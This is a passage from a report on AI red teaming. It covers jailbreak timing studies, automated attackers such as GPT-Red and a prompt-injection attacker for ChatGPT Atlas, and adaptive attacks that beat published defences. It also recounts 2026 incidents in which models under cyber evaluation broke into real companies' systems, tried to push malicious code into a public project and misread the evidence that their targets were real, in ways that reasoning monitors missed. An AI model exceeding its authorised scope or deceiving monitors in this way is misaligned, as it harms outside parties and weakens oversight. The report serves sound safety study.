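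The times varied by subject and developer. Getting help with biological weapons took about five hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. Some developers' latest models lasted about half an hour and others about five hours. Differences in capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Davies attributed the improvements to deliberate investment in safeguards.

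Davies used these differences to explain why a model often looks robust in its developer's system card, yet people post abusive answers they have coaxed out of it within hours of the card's publication. The developer had concentrated on the most dangerous requests, and the public tried easier ones. Such posts are poor evidence that the testers lacked imagination, since the developer may have known that it had protected some subjects better than others.

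Fast breaks are much more informative in subjects that the developer tried to protect. In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's red team had got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. CybersecAsia describes what appears to be the same result, a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5.

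If OpenAI's testers had been as likely as the institute's to find that attack, averaging one success per six hours, they would have missed it in 60 hours of testing only about once in 20,000 times (e^(−60/6) ≈ 0.00005). We don't know how many hours they spent on this goal, but if OpenAI's files showed 60 hours of failed attempts at it on the same version, that would be good evidence that the institute's team could find something that OpenAI's could not. The institute's single success in six hours may still have been lucky. If the true average were 30 hours, equally capable testers would miss the attack in 60 hours about 14% of the time.

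The institute is also an unusual outsider. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with no guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to internal monitoring models. Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to its models at several stages of development, and the researchers found a new universal jailbreak. These testers had an insider's access but did not work for the developer, so their success does not show what a member of the public could do.

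### Testers who know the harm first-hand

Most of these contests tested whether people could elicit harms that were already listed. Testers from unusual backgrounds may be more useful for recognising unlisted harms. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They worked in South Korea, where people often look down on graduates of universities outside Seoul. A threat model written in California might well omit this prejudice.

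The researchers recruited 20 students and graduates of such universities and gave them some training and a set of general attack templates. Each then had 45 minutes to try to make a familiar chatbot, usually ChatGPT, produce harmful stereotypes about people like themselves. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 too ambiguous to classify.

Participants' experience influenced what they tried. One who worked as a tutor drew on what older colleagues had told him about parents who wanted tutors only from prestigious universities. Others used their memory of how a particular insult had felt to decide what to ask next. They also noticed failures that a keyword filter would not catch. Some marked an answer as harmful because the chatbot treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised the victim to work harder.

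The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that other people would have done worse with the same templates. The participants also judged their own success. The evidence that background changes what people recognise as harm is somewhat better. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than other people did, and another study in which medical professionals identified clinical risks that technical teams had missed.

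Participants' distress and negative feelings rose sharply during the session, and they came away thinking that others saw their group less favorably. Five of the 20 reacted in ways that worried the researchers, who recommended follow-up support. One said that when the chatbot insulted her, it felt like the whole world speaking. But self-esteem did not change significantly, and most participants said they would do it again. Fourteen thought the session was too short. The researchers had screened out seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so a developer that recruited without such checks might do more harm.

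A developer could reduce the burden by having people from the affected group help write the list of harms and grade a sample of conversations, while other testers produce the attacks. This would lose some of the follow-up questions that participants thought only they would have asked. Kim and colleagues suggest also counting good answers as achievements, so that testers are not rewarded only when the model insults them.

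Developers' own policies contain few plans to look for harms they have not already listed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies, which mainly concern catastrophic risks. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Companies may do more than they promise in writing. But if they do not search for unlisted harms, the people they hire, whatever their background, will have little chance of finding them.

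### Unequal access and the missing trial

In-house testers have several advantages over the public. They can study a model with its safeguards removed, see how a filter scored a failed attempt, and ask the engineer who built it. They can start months before release and repair a weakness before anyone else learns of it. They can discuss a dangerous finding with colleagues without publishing it. GAO's investigators had ordinary accounts with usage limits, and one company suspended their accounts after the test.

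These advantages should help insiders find more attacks, so when outsiders succeed without them, the case for a blind spot is stronger than the result alone suggests. But outsiders have advantages too. There are far more of them, they can keep trying for as long as the product is on sale, and they can wait for someone else to publish an attack. Only their successes attract attention. Almost 14,000 people tried Anthropic's public challenge, and most passed none of the eight questions. Someone who read only a news report about the one team that found a universal jailbreak would learn nothing about the rest.

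If the researcher in China who spoke of a "defense trap" was right, insiders' knowledge can also work against them. Access and mindset are then hard to separate, because an outsider who receives the developer's documents may also pick up some of its assumptions.

No published trial appears to have given in-house and outside testers the same model, access and time. Kim and colleagues call for direct comparisons between testers who belong to an affected group and those who do not, which would answer part of the question. Anthropic already has much of the procedure for a broader trial. In the tests in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), participants attacked a protected model through the same interface, pursued the same eight target questions and reported how long each attack took to develop. The company could give its own staff the same task.

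An even better trial would vary access to internal documents separately from testers' backgrounds. A developer could form two groups of insiders and two of outsiders, and give the documents to one group of each. The insiders would have to come from teams that had not worked on the model, or they would already know too much. Everyone would have the same number of paid hours on the same fixed version of the model, and the graders would not know who had produced each attack. If outsiders found different attacks from insiders both with and without the documents, background would be the likely reason. If the difference disappeared when both had the documents, access would explain it.

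### Fresh eyes and lost knowledge

A developer that brings in outsiders must also decide how long to keep them. In 2017, Maillart and colleagues studied 35 public bug bounty programmes for ordinary software on the platform HackerOne. After each discovery, a bug hunter's chance of finding another flaw in the same programme fell quickly, and the rewards did not rise fast enough to compensate. Hunters therefore had a strong incentive to move to newly launched programmes, where easy flaws remained.

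This decline fits the idea that each person has a limited stock of approaches. But returns would also fall even if testers had no blind spots, especially in a public programme, where competitors find some of the remaining flaws.

Regulators have made some rotation compulsory without waiting for better evidence. Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, certain firms must have testers simulate real attacks on their live systems, normally at least every three years. Firms that use their own staff must hire external testers for every third test, and the largest banks must use external testers every time. At the normal interval, a firm could go nine years between external tests, which would be far too long for an AI developer that replaces its models every few months. A developer that tested each major release and used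 external testers for every third one might bring them in once or twice a year.

Another part of the same law may be more useful to copy. Even when the testers are employees, the firm must get its information about likely attackers from an outside provider. This brings a different view into the threat model while leaving the testing to people who know the systems. The rule is meant to fix gaps in coverage, which a new team would repeat if it worked from the old list. The law is not evidence that either rule works.

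Rotation has been studied for longer in financial auditing, with mixed results. In 2002, Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds compared American companies by how long they had kept the same audit firm. They found that financial reports were of lower quality in the first two or three years than in the middle period, and found no decline after nine years or more. Italy has long required companies to change audit firms periodically. Cameran and colleagues reported in 2015 that the incoming firms there worked unusually long hours, but the quality of the audited accounts was lower in the first three years after a change.

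The results look better when only the person in charge changes. China requires the partner who leads an audit to step down after five years, but the audit firm can stay. Lennox, Wu and Zhang found in 2014 that auditors made more corrections to companies' accounts in the new partner's first year and in the old partner's last. The new partner may have noticed things the old one had stopped seeing, and the old partner may have worked more carefully because a successor would soon review the same accounts.

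Auditors check accounts against established rules, so these studies are better evidence about diligence and familiarity than about inventing new attacks. Still, they suggest that a newcomer does better with the previous team's files than without them, and that in-house testers might search harder if they knew someone else would soon test the same model. A developer could easily try the second idea.

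Whether rotating in a new team helps depends on how long the newcomers need to learn the system. Suppose the regular testers would find two new flaws a week in a six-week test, or 12 in all. Newcomers would find none while learning the system and five a week afterwards. If they learn it in two weeks, they will find 20 flaws, but if they need four weeks, they will find only 10. Rotation is therefore most promising for a simple chat product that the regular team has tested for a long time, and least promising for a complicated agent that few people understand. It also works better if the newcomers' training differs from the regular team's.

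Good records shorten the learning period, but they can pass on the old team's habits. A newcomer who starts by reading 400 failed attempts may keep looking in the familiar places, like the expert chess players. A developer could let newcomers attack the model for the first few days with only basic instructions before giving them the logs. Replacing a third of the team at a time would keep people who could explain what isn't in the logs.

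## The 2026 test-environment incidents: one contractor, four laboratories

Outside testers make assumptions too, and when several developers hire the same tester, one wrong assumption can affect them all. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. All four companies had commissioned the tests from one contractor, Irregular. The testers were measuring the models' hacking ability and had deliberately switched off some safeguards, so these were not cases of testers missing a jailbreak. The incidents show how well clients and contractors check their assumptions about their own tests.

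Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv formerly called Pattern Labs, ran capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic told its models in writing that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular. OpenAI (2026) reports that its models had received the same false information.

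In one scenario, Irregular had also invented a company whose name matched a real web address. According to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular normally checks for such overlaps, but its staff overlooked this little-known address. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a few, a model found the real company online and attacked it as if it were the target.

### Who noticed, and when

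Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, dates the breaches to May, but Anthropic later traced one of its own to January. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until late July. Anthropic went looking only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a different test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The rest followed quickly:

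| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing old test runs, sees signs of internet access and stops all its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and starts contacting the affected organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
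| By 7 August | Meta's incident is public |
| 18 September | Google confirms that its model Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May |

So nobody checked the assumption for about six months, and Anthropic took one day to find that it was wrong. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Irregular said it had notified all the relevant developers in late July and that Google's incident had the same cause as the others (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google waited longest to go public. The company said the incidents had caused no damage and that it did not regard them as misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend (Xinhua, 2026, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*).

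### What the review of 141,006 runs found

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six of those runs, or about one run in 23,500. In the most serious incident, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

Incidents this rare are hard to catch by reading logs. Someone who read 1,000 of these runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Irregular adds that the trouble usually began hundreds of steps into a run, and that hacking-test logs are full of suspicious activity anyway. But the connection was open whether or not a model used it, so anyone who had tried to reach an outside website from one of the misconfigured machines would probably have found the fault at once.

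The review relied on AI agents to search for the relevant runs, and they missed a set that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered this in August, while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that it had asked to investigate. That set contained a fourth incident, the one from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity, and examined 9.2 million of them more closely. It found no further cases as severe.

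Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, largely because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on their own statements. It now thought the models had also been reckless and interpreted the evidence in a biased way.

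The main evidence for bias came from an experiment with Claude Mythos 5, the model in the incident that worried Anthropic most. The researchers showed fresh copies of the model each result from that run, one at a time and without the preceding steps. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised such signs after about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also tested automated monitors that read a model's reasoning, and found they would have missed this incident because they accepted the model's explanation that everything was simulated.

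A language model is not a person, so this is only an analogy for human reviewers, but it suggests that a second reviewer should see the raw results before the first tester's explanation. A reviewer who starts with the explanation may adopt the mistake in it and is less likely to notice that something is wrong.

The contractor's mistake also exposed a gap in what Anthropic's in-house tests covered. Before release, the company had never given a model an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution, so its tests did not reveal behaviour this severe. Anthropic has since added such an exercise to its tests.

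### The UK institute's incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident in the same month, but it had deliberately given its models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. The institute found no resulting harm.

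Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The institute had told the models which simulated networks to attack and named some systems as off limits but, as OpenAI points out, had not explained what they were allowed to do on the open internet. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task look impossible unless the model went out of bounds.

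The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, security staff noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems and contained the problem within about an hour. This was much faster than in the Irregular case, though the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Its general security monitoring caught the traffic afterward.

AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier models, and it acknowledged that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. This underlying mistake resembles the "paradox of expertise" that Davis saw in intelligence analysts.

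The institute had generally been careful about test environments. In March it had introduced a benchmark for whether models can break out of their sandboxes, the sealed environments in which they run. On 7 July it published an exercise in which it used AI models to look for misconfigurations in its own research platform. Neither project was likely to reveal this problem, because no model broke out and the institute had allowed the internet access deliberately.

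Anthropic also had little time to warn the institute. It identified its three incidents, one of which involved Mythos 5, on 24 July, the day before the institute's trouble began. Anthropic says it notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, but does not mention notifying the institute.

Afterwards the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring, changed how it designs tests and resumed most of the work, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes.

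### Relying on one outside tester

If four developers hire the same outside tester, they have something closer to one check than four independent ones, because the tester's mistakes affect all of them at once. This is the extreme case of the covariance in the probability models.

Suppose each contractor has a 5% chance per year of making a serious mistake in its test design. If four developers use four different contractors whose mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one developer is affected is about 19% (1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 0.19), but there is almost no chance that all four are. If they share a contractor, there is a 5% chance that all four are affected and a 95% chance that none is. Sharing a contractor therefore makes it less likely that any developer is affected, but a mistake leaves none of them with a sound test to compare against.

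Sharing a contractor helped when the fault was in the test environment. Irregular warned OpenAI within two days of hearing from Anthropic, and a single repair protected every client. It would be worse if Irregular's testers routinely overlooked a kind of attack, because nothing would draw attention to the gap. All four developers could then release models with the same weakness, each with an outside tester's report that found no problem.

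The Irregular case is only indirect evidence of that danger, since it concerned the set-up of a test rather than the search for attacks. But it shows that four large clients can use the same contractor for months without any of them noticing a basic fault. Each may have assumed that the contractor or another client had checked, though nothing in their statements confirms or rules this out.

Hiring a second contractor would help only if it worked differently from the first, and formally independent organisations can still learn their methods from each other. AISI wrote that giving models internet access and disabling their filters had been common practice in tests of this kind. AISI is a government body with its own staff and systems, yet it too had published research with Irregular.

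### Was it just a configuration error?

Many people would say that these incidents show nothing about how testers think, only that somebody left a connection open and somebody else picked an unlucky name. Constantin argues that this is a story about managing a supplier, because a single environment was badly configured, and that it would be a story about what models can do if four developers had lost control of four models. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called keeping models offline during tests a matter of "basic control measures."

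Time pressure could also explain much of it. Irregular typically had 48 to 72 hours to run at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. Its first fix, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by Semafor, was to cut off internet access for every model it tests, which required no new way of thinking.

This reading is convincing about how the error arose but less so about why it lasted. A slip can open a connection, but for it to stay open from January to July, people at several companies had to keep believing it was closed. The word "misunderstanding" also suggests more than a slip. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that it was unclear how each side expected these tests, which typically had internet access, to run. Irregular, however, has said that the access was unintentional. If the source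 is right, Irregular's staff and their clients may have had different expectations of the same test and never compared them.

Misconfiguration explains the institute's incident less well, because the institute's main decision was deliberate. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) classes the incident as a failure of authorisation rather than a sandbox escape. The institute knew the connection was open but misjudged what a more capable model would do with it.

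An unexamined mindset, a lack of time, or a job that each side left to the other seems to fit both cases better than groupthink. No published account mentions anyone who doubted the set-up and kept quiet or gave in to colleagues.

### What a key assumptions check would have asked

A key assumptions check on these tests might have covered the following:

| Assumption | Question |
|---|---|
| The test machines are offline | Who last tried to connect from one of them, and when? |
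| The target company does not exist | Has anyone checked the name since we wrote the scenario? |
| The other organisation has checked the set-up | Which person there is responsible for it? |
| A model with internet access will use it only to fetch tools | Which models did we observe doing this, and how capable were they? |
| We would notice if a model went too far | Would we notice during the run, or only afterwards? |

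Writing assumptions down would not have been enough. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argued that evaluators should state the assumptions behind their tests and defend them, but Anthropic had already written the crucial assumption into the instructions to its models. There it read as a description of the test, and nobody treated it as a claim that could be false. The useful part of the check is the second column, which requires an answer from a named person.

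Irregular plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its clients, and has created an internal team to challenge its assumptions about security and containment. It also wants to check invented names before every run, because people register new web addresses all the time. Its published plans do not include results, so it is too early to say whether the new team will find anything.

All five questions come from people who know what went wrong. In January, a conscientious tester could have listed dozens of other assumptions, about the scoring, the software versions or the difficulty of the task, and most would have been true. Hindsight makes the important ones stand out, as it did with the eight reports on Cuba. Still, even without knowing the outcome, a tester had reason to put the question about the connection near the top of the list, because it would have taken little effort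 to answer and a mistake could harm people who had nothing to do with the test.

News of another organization's failure can also prompt people to ask the right question, as it did at Anthropic. But the institute began its test four days after the same news, with the internet connection open. The warning may not have seemed to apply, because OpenAI had described models escaping from a closed environment and the institute's was open by design.

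## Comparisons of automated and human attackers

Developers can also use programs to attack their models. A program can make thousands of attempts overnight, without the fatigue or discouragement that can slow human testers. But people build the program and choose what it looks for, so it may miss some of the same attacks they would.

### How an automated attacker works

Most automated attackers work toward a goal that people set, such as getting an email assistant to forward a private document. A generator, usually a language model, writes an attempt, and a scorer rates how close the target's response came to the goal. The program uses the scores to decide what to try next, and the loop repeats. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that human attackers follow the same loop.

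Some attack programs keep a pool of their best attempts and have a language model write variations on them. In the version Nasr's team built, another model scored each attempt from 1 to 10 and wrote comments on it. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the attacking model to make it more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to build an automated attacker that targets the agent in its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas. The attacker specialises in prompt injections, which are instructions planted in something an agent reads, such as an email, to turn the agent against its user. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the attacker can try a draft in a simulator and read the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders never see, before it commits to an attack.

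### Where human assumptions enter

Even when attacks are automated, people have to choose the goals. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a system that accepts goals in ordinary language and then runs the attacks itself. In one case study with 68 goals, it launched 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, with a success rate of roughly 85%. The system's developers think such work would otherwise take weeks. But if the airline's testers had given such a system their own list of goals, it might have tried thousands of ways to get offensive text or a stranger's booking without ever trying to get an undeserved voucher.

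The scorer reflects someone's idea of success, and an attacking program will exploit any mistake in it. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained its strongest published attacker. During this work, attacking models often succeeded only technically, by making a harmless request that led the target to break the wording of a rule. Nasr's team checked successful attacks by hand because attackers can also fool machine graders.

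The examples a program trains on also limit it. GPT-Red practised on scenarios adapted from OpenAI's ordinary training tasks. In each, it could alter only a few unimportant files or one thing the target read, such as a search result. Many real attackers have no more control than that, but one who ran several websites could attack in ways GPT-Red never practised.

### Manual and automated attempts on Crucible

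In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts on Crucible, a public site where people practise attacking language models. The researchers work for Dreadnode, which runs the site. Over 400 days, 1,674 users tried 30 challenges, such as extracting a secret that a model had been instructed to protect.

The researchers treated each user's work on each challenge as one case. Users succeeded in 69.5% of the cases that involved automation and 47.6% of those that didn't. Only 347 cases, about 5%, involved automation. The success rate was 76.9% when users relied entirely on automation and 63.1% when they combined it with manual work.

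Users chose their own methods, so these figures do not measure how much automation itself helped. People who can write an attack program may be better attackers anyway. Those who turned to a program after failing by hand were probably working on harder challenges, which could explain why the mixed cases went less well. The researchers also had to infer who had used a program, partly from the number and timing of requests. When they used two language models to label the sessions, one labeled 580 as automated and the other 881.

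The clearest difference was in persistence. Automated sessions averaged about 470 attempts, and manual ones averaged eight. One program succeeded on its 614th attempt. Successful manual attacks were faster, with a median time of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automated ones, partly because people rarely write programs for easy challenges.

Every challenge on Crucible has a fixed goal, so the results suggest that programs search well, but they cannot show whether a program would notice a harm that the site's designers left out.

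### Twelve defences and a contest

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks got through. Many had tested with a fixed set of old attacks, or with a program that did not adapt to the defence. When Nasr's team adapted its attacks, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences, while an adaptive program succeeded more than 95% of the time. GAO's investigators similarly found that their prewritten prompts failed and improvised ones worked.

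The team also held a contest with more than 500 participants and prizes of up to $8,000. Contestants and a search program attacked the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. Together, the contestants broke all 29, while the program broke 69%. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

The perfect human score combines the results of many contestants. If each contestant had only a 1% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one of 200 working independently would succeed would be about 87% (1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87). The program had only one run at each scenario, and Nasr and colleagues think several fresh starts would have helped it considerably. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others. The program seems to have been about as good as a strong individual contestant.

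The automated attacker could make up to 800 queries per scenario but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. It tried many disguises, formats and languages, but the researchers noticed no completely new strategy on a quick inspection. More attempts from the same starting point would probably have added little.

### Attackers that developers build

By July 2026, OpenAI had a much stronger attacker, GPT-Red. It started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained through self-play. GPT-Red earned rewards for successful attacks, while a group of defending models, training at the same time, earned rewards for resisting the attacks and finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this training as for some of its largest training runs of the same type.

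To compare GPT-Red with people, Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, removed the human-written attacks and had GPT-Red write its own against the same model, GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans.

The studies measured success differently, so this result does not necessarily reverse the earlier one. Wallace and colleagues reported average success rates, whereas Nasr's team counted a scenario as broken if anyone in the crowd succeeded. GPT-Red could also test its drafts on the target. Ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as humans when it had to submit a single untested attack, and much better when it could test attacks first. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

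GPT-Red's training taught it more than how to repeat attacks it had practised. On ten data-theft tasks, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 used the same tools and did about equally well on the easy ones, but GPT-Red kept making progress after GPT-5.5 stalled. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved three aims that people had chosen, including getting the agent to sell an expensive item for 50 cents.

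Automated attackers can also invent new methods of attack. An early version of GPT-Red found a class of attack that was new to OpenAI, although other researchers discovered it independently at about the same time. This class of attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained to resist it. The Atlas attacker used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports.

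Automated attacks have also beaten other developers' safeguards. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that an automated attack beat the Anthropic filters against which people had found one full universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours of effort. The attack cost about $330 to run, though the institute's researchers had spent months developing it.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The new model resisted every human attack in the 2025 contest data, and GPT-Red's own success rate in those scenarios fell below 4%. Neither result proves that the model is hard to break, because the human attacks were old and the model had trained on attacks from the program that was now testing it. The researchers partly addressed this by keeping some scenarios and types of attack out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted these between just over 50% and 89% of the time. GPT-Red was trained less on jailbreaks,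 images and long conversations, so its failure to break the model in those areas is less reassuring, and outsiders found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The argument about coverage

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that comparisons like the one on Crucible measure how well attackers search for a given set of harms, not whether that set is complete. A benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks, fixes in advance which harms count. A program can search for those harms more thoroughly than people can, but it cannot detect the ones the benchmark omits. Most benchmarks are in English and reflect the laws and institutions of a few countries, so Gaikwad expects the missing harms to be concentrated elsewhere. People who know those places would have to add the harms to the benchmark before a program could search for them.

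Gaikwad finds a precedent in cryptography. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by their mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson studied fraud against cash machines and found that almost all of it exploited faulty software, careless installation or weak procedures at the banks. Researchers later learned to recover secret keys by timing a computation, measuring its use of electricity or provoking hardware errors. Gaikwad attributes these methods to people who knew about subjects that cryptographers had considered out of scope, rather than to better mathematical attacks.

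Medicine provides two more examples. From 1977 to 1993 the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials, so evidence on doses and side effects came mostly from men. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones.

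The medical examples fit the argument less well. The agency excluded women deliberately, to protect them, so people knew about the gap. Researchers had documented the problem with oximeters years before 2020, but nobody fixed it. Neither failure came mainly from a lack of imagination, so an outsider with a new idea might have changed little.

Incidents after release can also show developers which harms they missed. Gaikwad accepts that this helps, but argues that incident databases rely mostly on English-language news. A developer that quickly fixes the problems it hears about may still never hear about a harm to people who speak another language.

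### A test in six languages

Gaikwad ran a small experiment with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. The target was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. A program translated the requests into five languages, and Llama Guard, another Meta model, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Gaikwad left out the 25 copyright requests because they tested ability more than safety. For example, the model could not write fluent song lyrics in Yoruba at all. The other 75 produced the following numbers of unsafe answers:

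| Language | Standard requests (50) | Requests with added context (25) | Total (75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Prompts in the five languages drew 35 unsafe answers out of 375 (9.3%), while the English prompts drew none. Gaikwad calculated that a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 770 tries. That calculation treats the 375 prompts as unrelated, although they are the same 75 requests repeated in five languages. Looking at one language at a time avoids this problem. Eight requests got unsafe answers in Swahili but not in English, and none did the reverse. If language made no difference, the chance that all eight would be unsafe in Swahili rather than English would be 1 in 256 (0.5^8).

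The difference is probably real, but its cause is uncertain. Translation may have altered the requests, and Llama Guard may make more mistakes in some languages than in others. No Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba answers. But machine translation drops slang and local references, so Gaikwad thinks the true gap may be larger. The model is also small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the result is weak evidence about the leading models.

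Even if the gap is real, the experiment supports only part of the argument. Every request came from an existing list, so the test revealed no missing category of harm. Also, once a person had thought of adding five languages, measuring the gap took about two hours on a laptop, with programs doing the translation and grading.

The experiment did not compare an automated attacker with native speakers either. Gaikwad acknowledges that the main claim would be wrong if an automated attacker limited to an English-centred list of harms found local harms as often as local people did.

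### Can a model suggest what is missing?

A program that only varies its attempts at a fixed goal will not add a new goal, but a developer can ask a language model to write the goals as well.

At OpenAI, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) split red teaming into two steps and automated the first, which was to produce a varied set of attack goals (*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*). OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* reports that more capable models help brainstorm such goals, but that automated attackers had often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that did not work. The discoveries by GPT-Red and the Atlas attacker suggest that this weakness has diminished.

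Those discoveries were new ways to reach goals that people had set, and finding these is easier to automate than recognising a new harm. A program can check whether an agent forwarded a document, but someone has to judge whether an unfamiliar kind of answer harms anyone, and the people affected may be best able to do that. In the South Korean study, for instance, some participants objected to advice that treated discrimination against them as a fact of life.

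A model may know about many harms that a team has overlooked. If asked how customers might abuse an agent that issues vouchers, a current model would probably mention polite people claiming vouchers they had not earned, because businesses have written a great deal about fraud. It would be less likely to suggest a harm that few people have described, or one discussed mainly in a language with little written material. And if it suggested 500 harms, the team would have to choose which 20 to test, and might leave out an important one.

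A developer could test this by giving the same list of harms to a model and to people from several countries, and asking each to add what is missing. Judges from the places concerned would rate the additions without knowing whether a person or the model wrote them. The product should be new, so that the model cannot repeat published reports of its failures. If the model's additions included most of the serious harms that people named, Gaikwad's case for outside evaluators would be much weaker. If people named many that the model left out, the developer could use those harms to decide which outsiders to recruit.

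### Errors that language models share

Asking several models for suggestions would help less if they all overlooked the same things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions given to 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

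Later studies tested models as graders. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge pairs of statements, for example on whether one followed from the other. In one set of 1,000 pairs, there were 51 on which all nine models disagreed with the majority of 100 human judges. If the models had erred independently, the expected number would have been less than one. More sophisticated ways of counting the votes barely helped.

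Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. They estimated how many independent graders a panel was worth with the formula

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of graders and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Their main panel had ten graders, which they made by giving five small open models two styles of instructions each. The average correlation was 0.206, so the panel was worth about 3.5 independent graders. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only about 1.4. On questions about safety the correlation was 0.60.

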